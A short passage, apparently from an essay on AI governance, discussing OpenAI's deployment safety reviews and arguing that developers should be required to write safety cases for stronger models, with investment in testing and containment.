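Mowshowitz doubted that all this would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI really did it. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. It says only that an advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it does not require the most important check in the process.

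Anyone who believes present research is harmless should lose little by accepting a rule like this. A developer could have written the safety case for GPT-3 in a page or two, because the model could do so little. Stronger models need longer cases, and at some point the developer can't complete one. That point may come well before models become dangerous, in which case some harmless projects would have to wait. A developer that wants to avoid the wait has good reason to fund better tests and stronger containment now.
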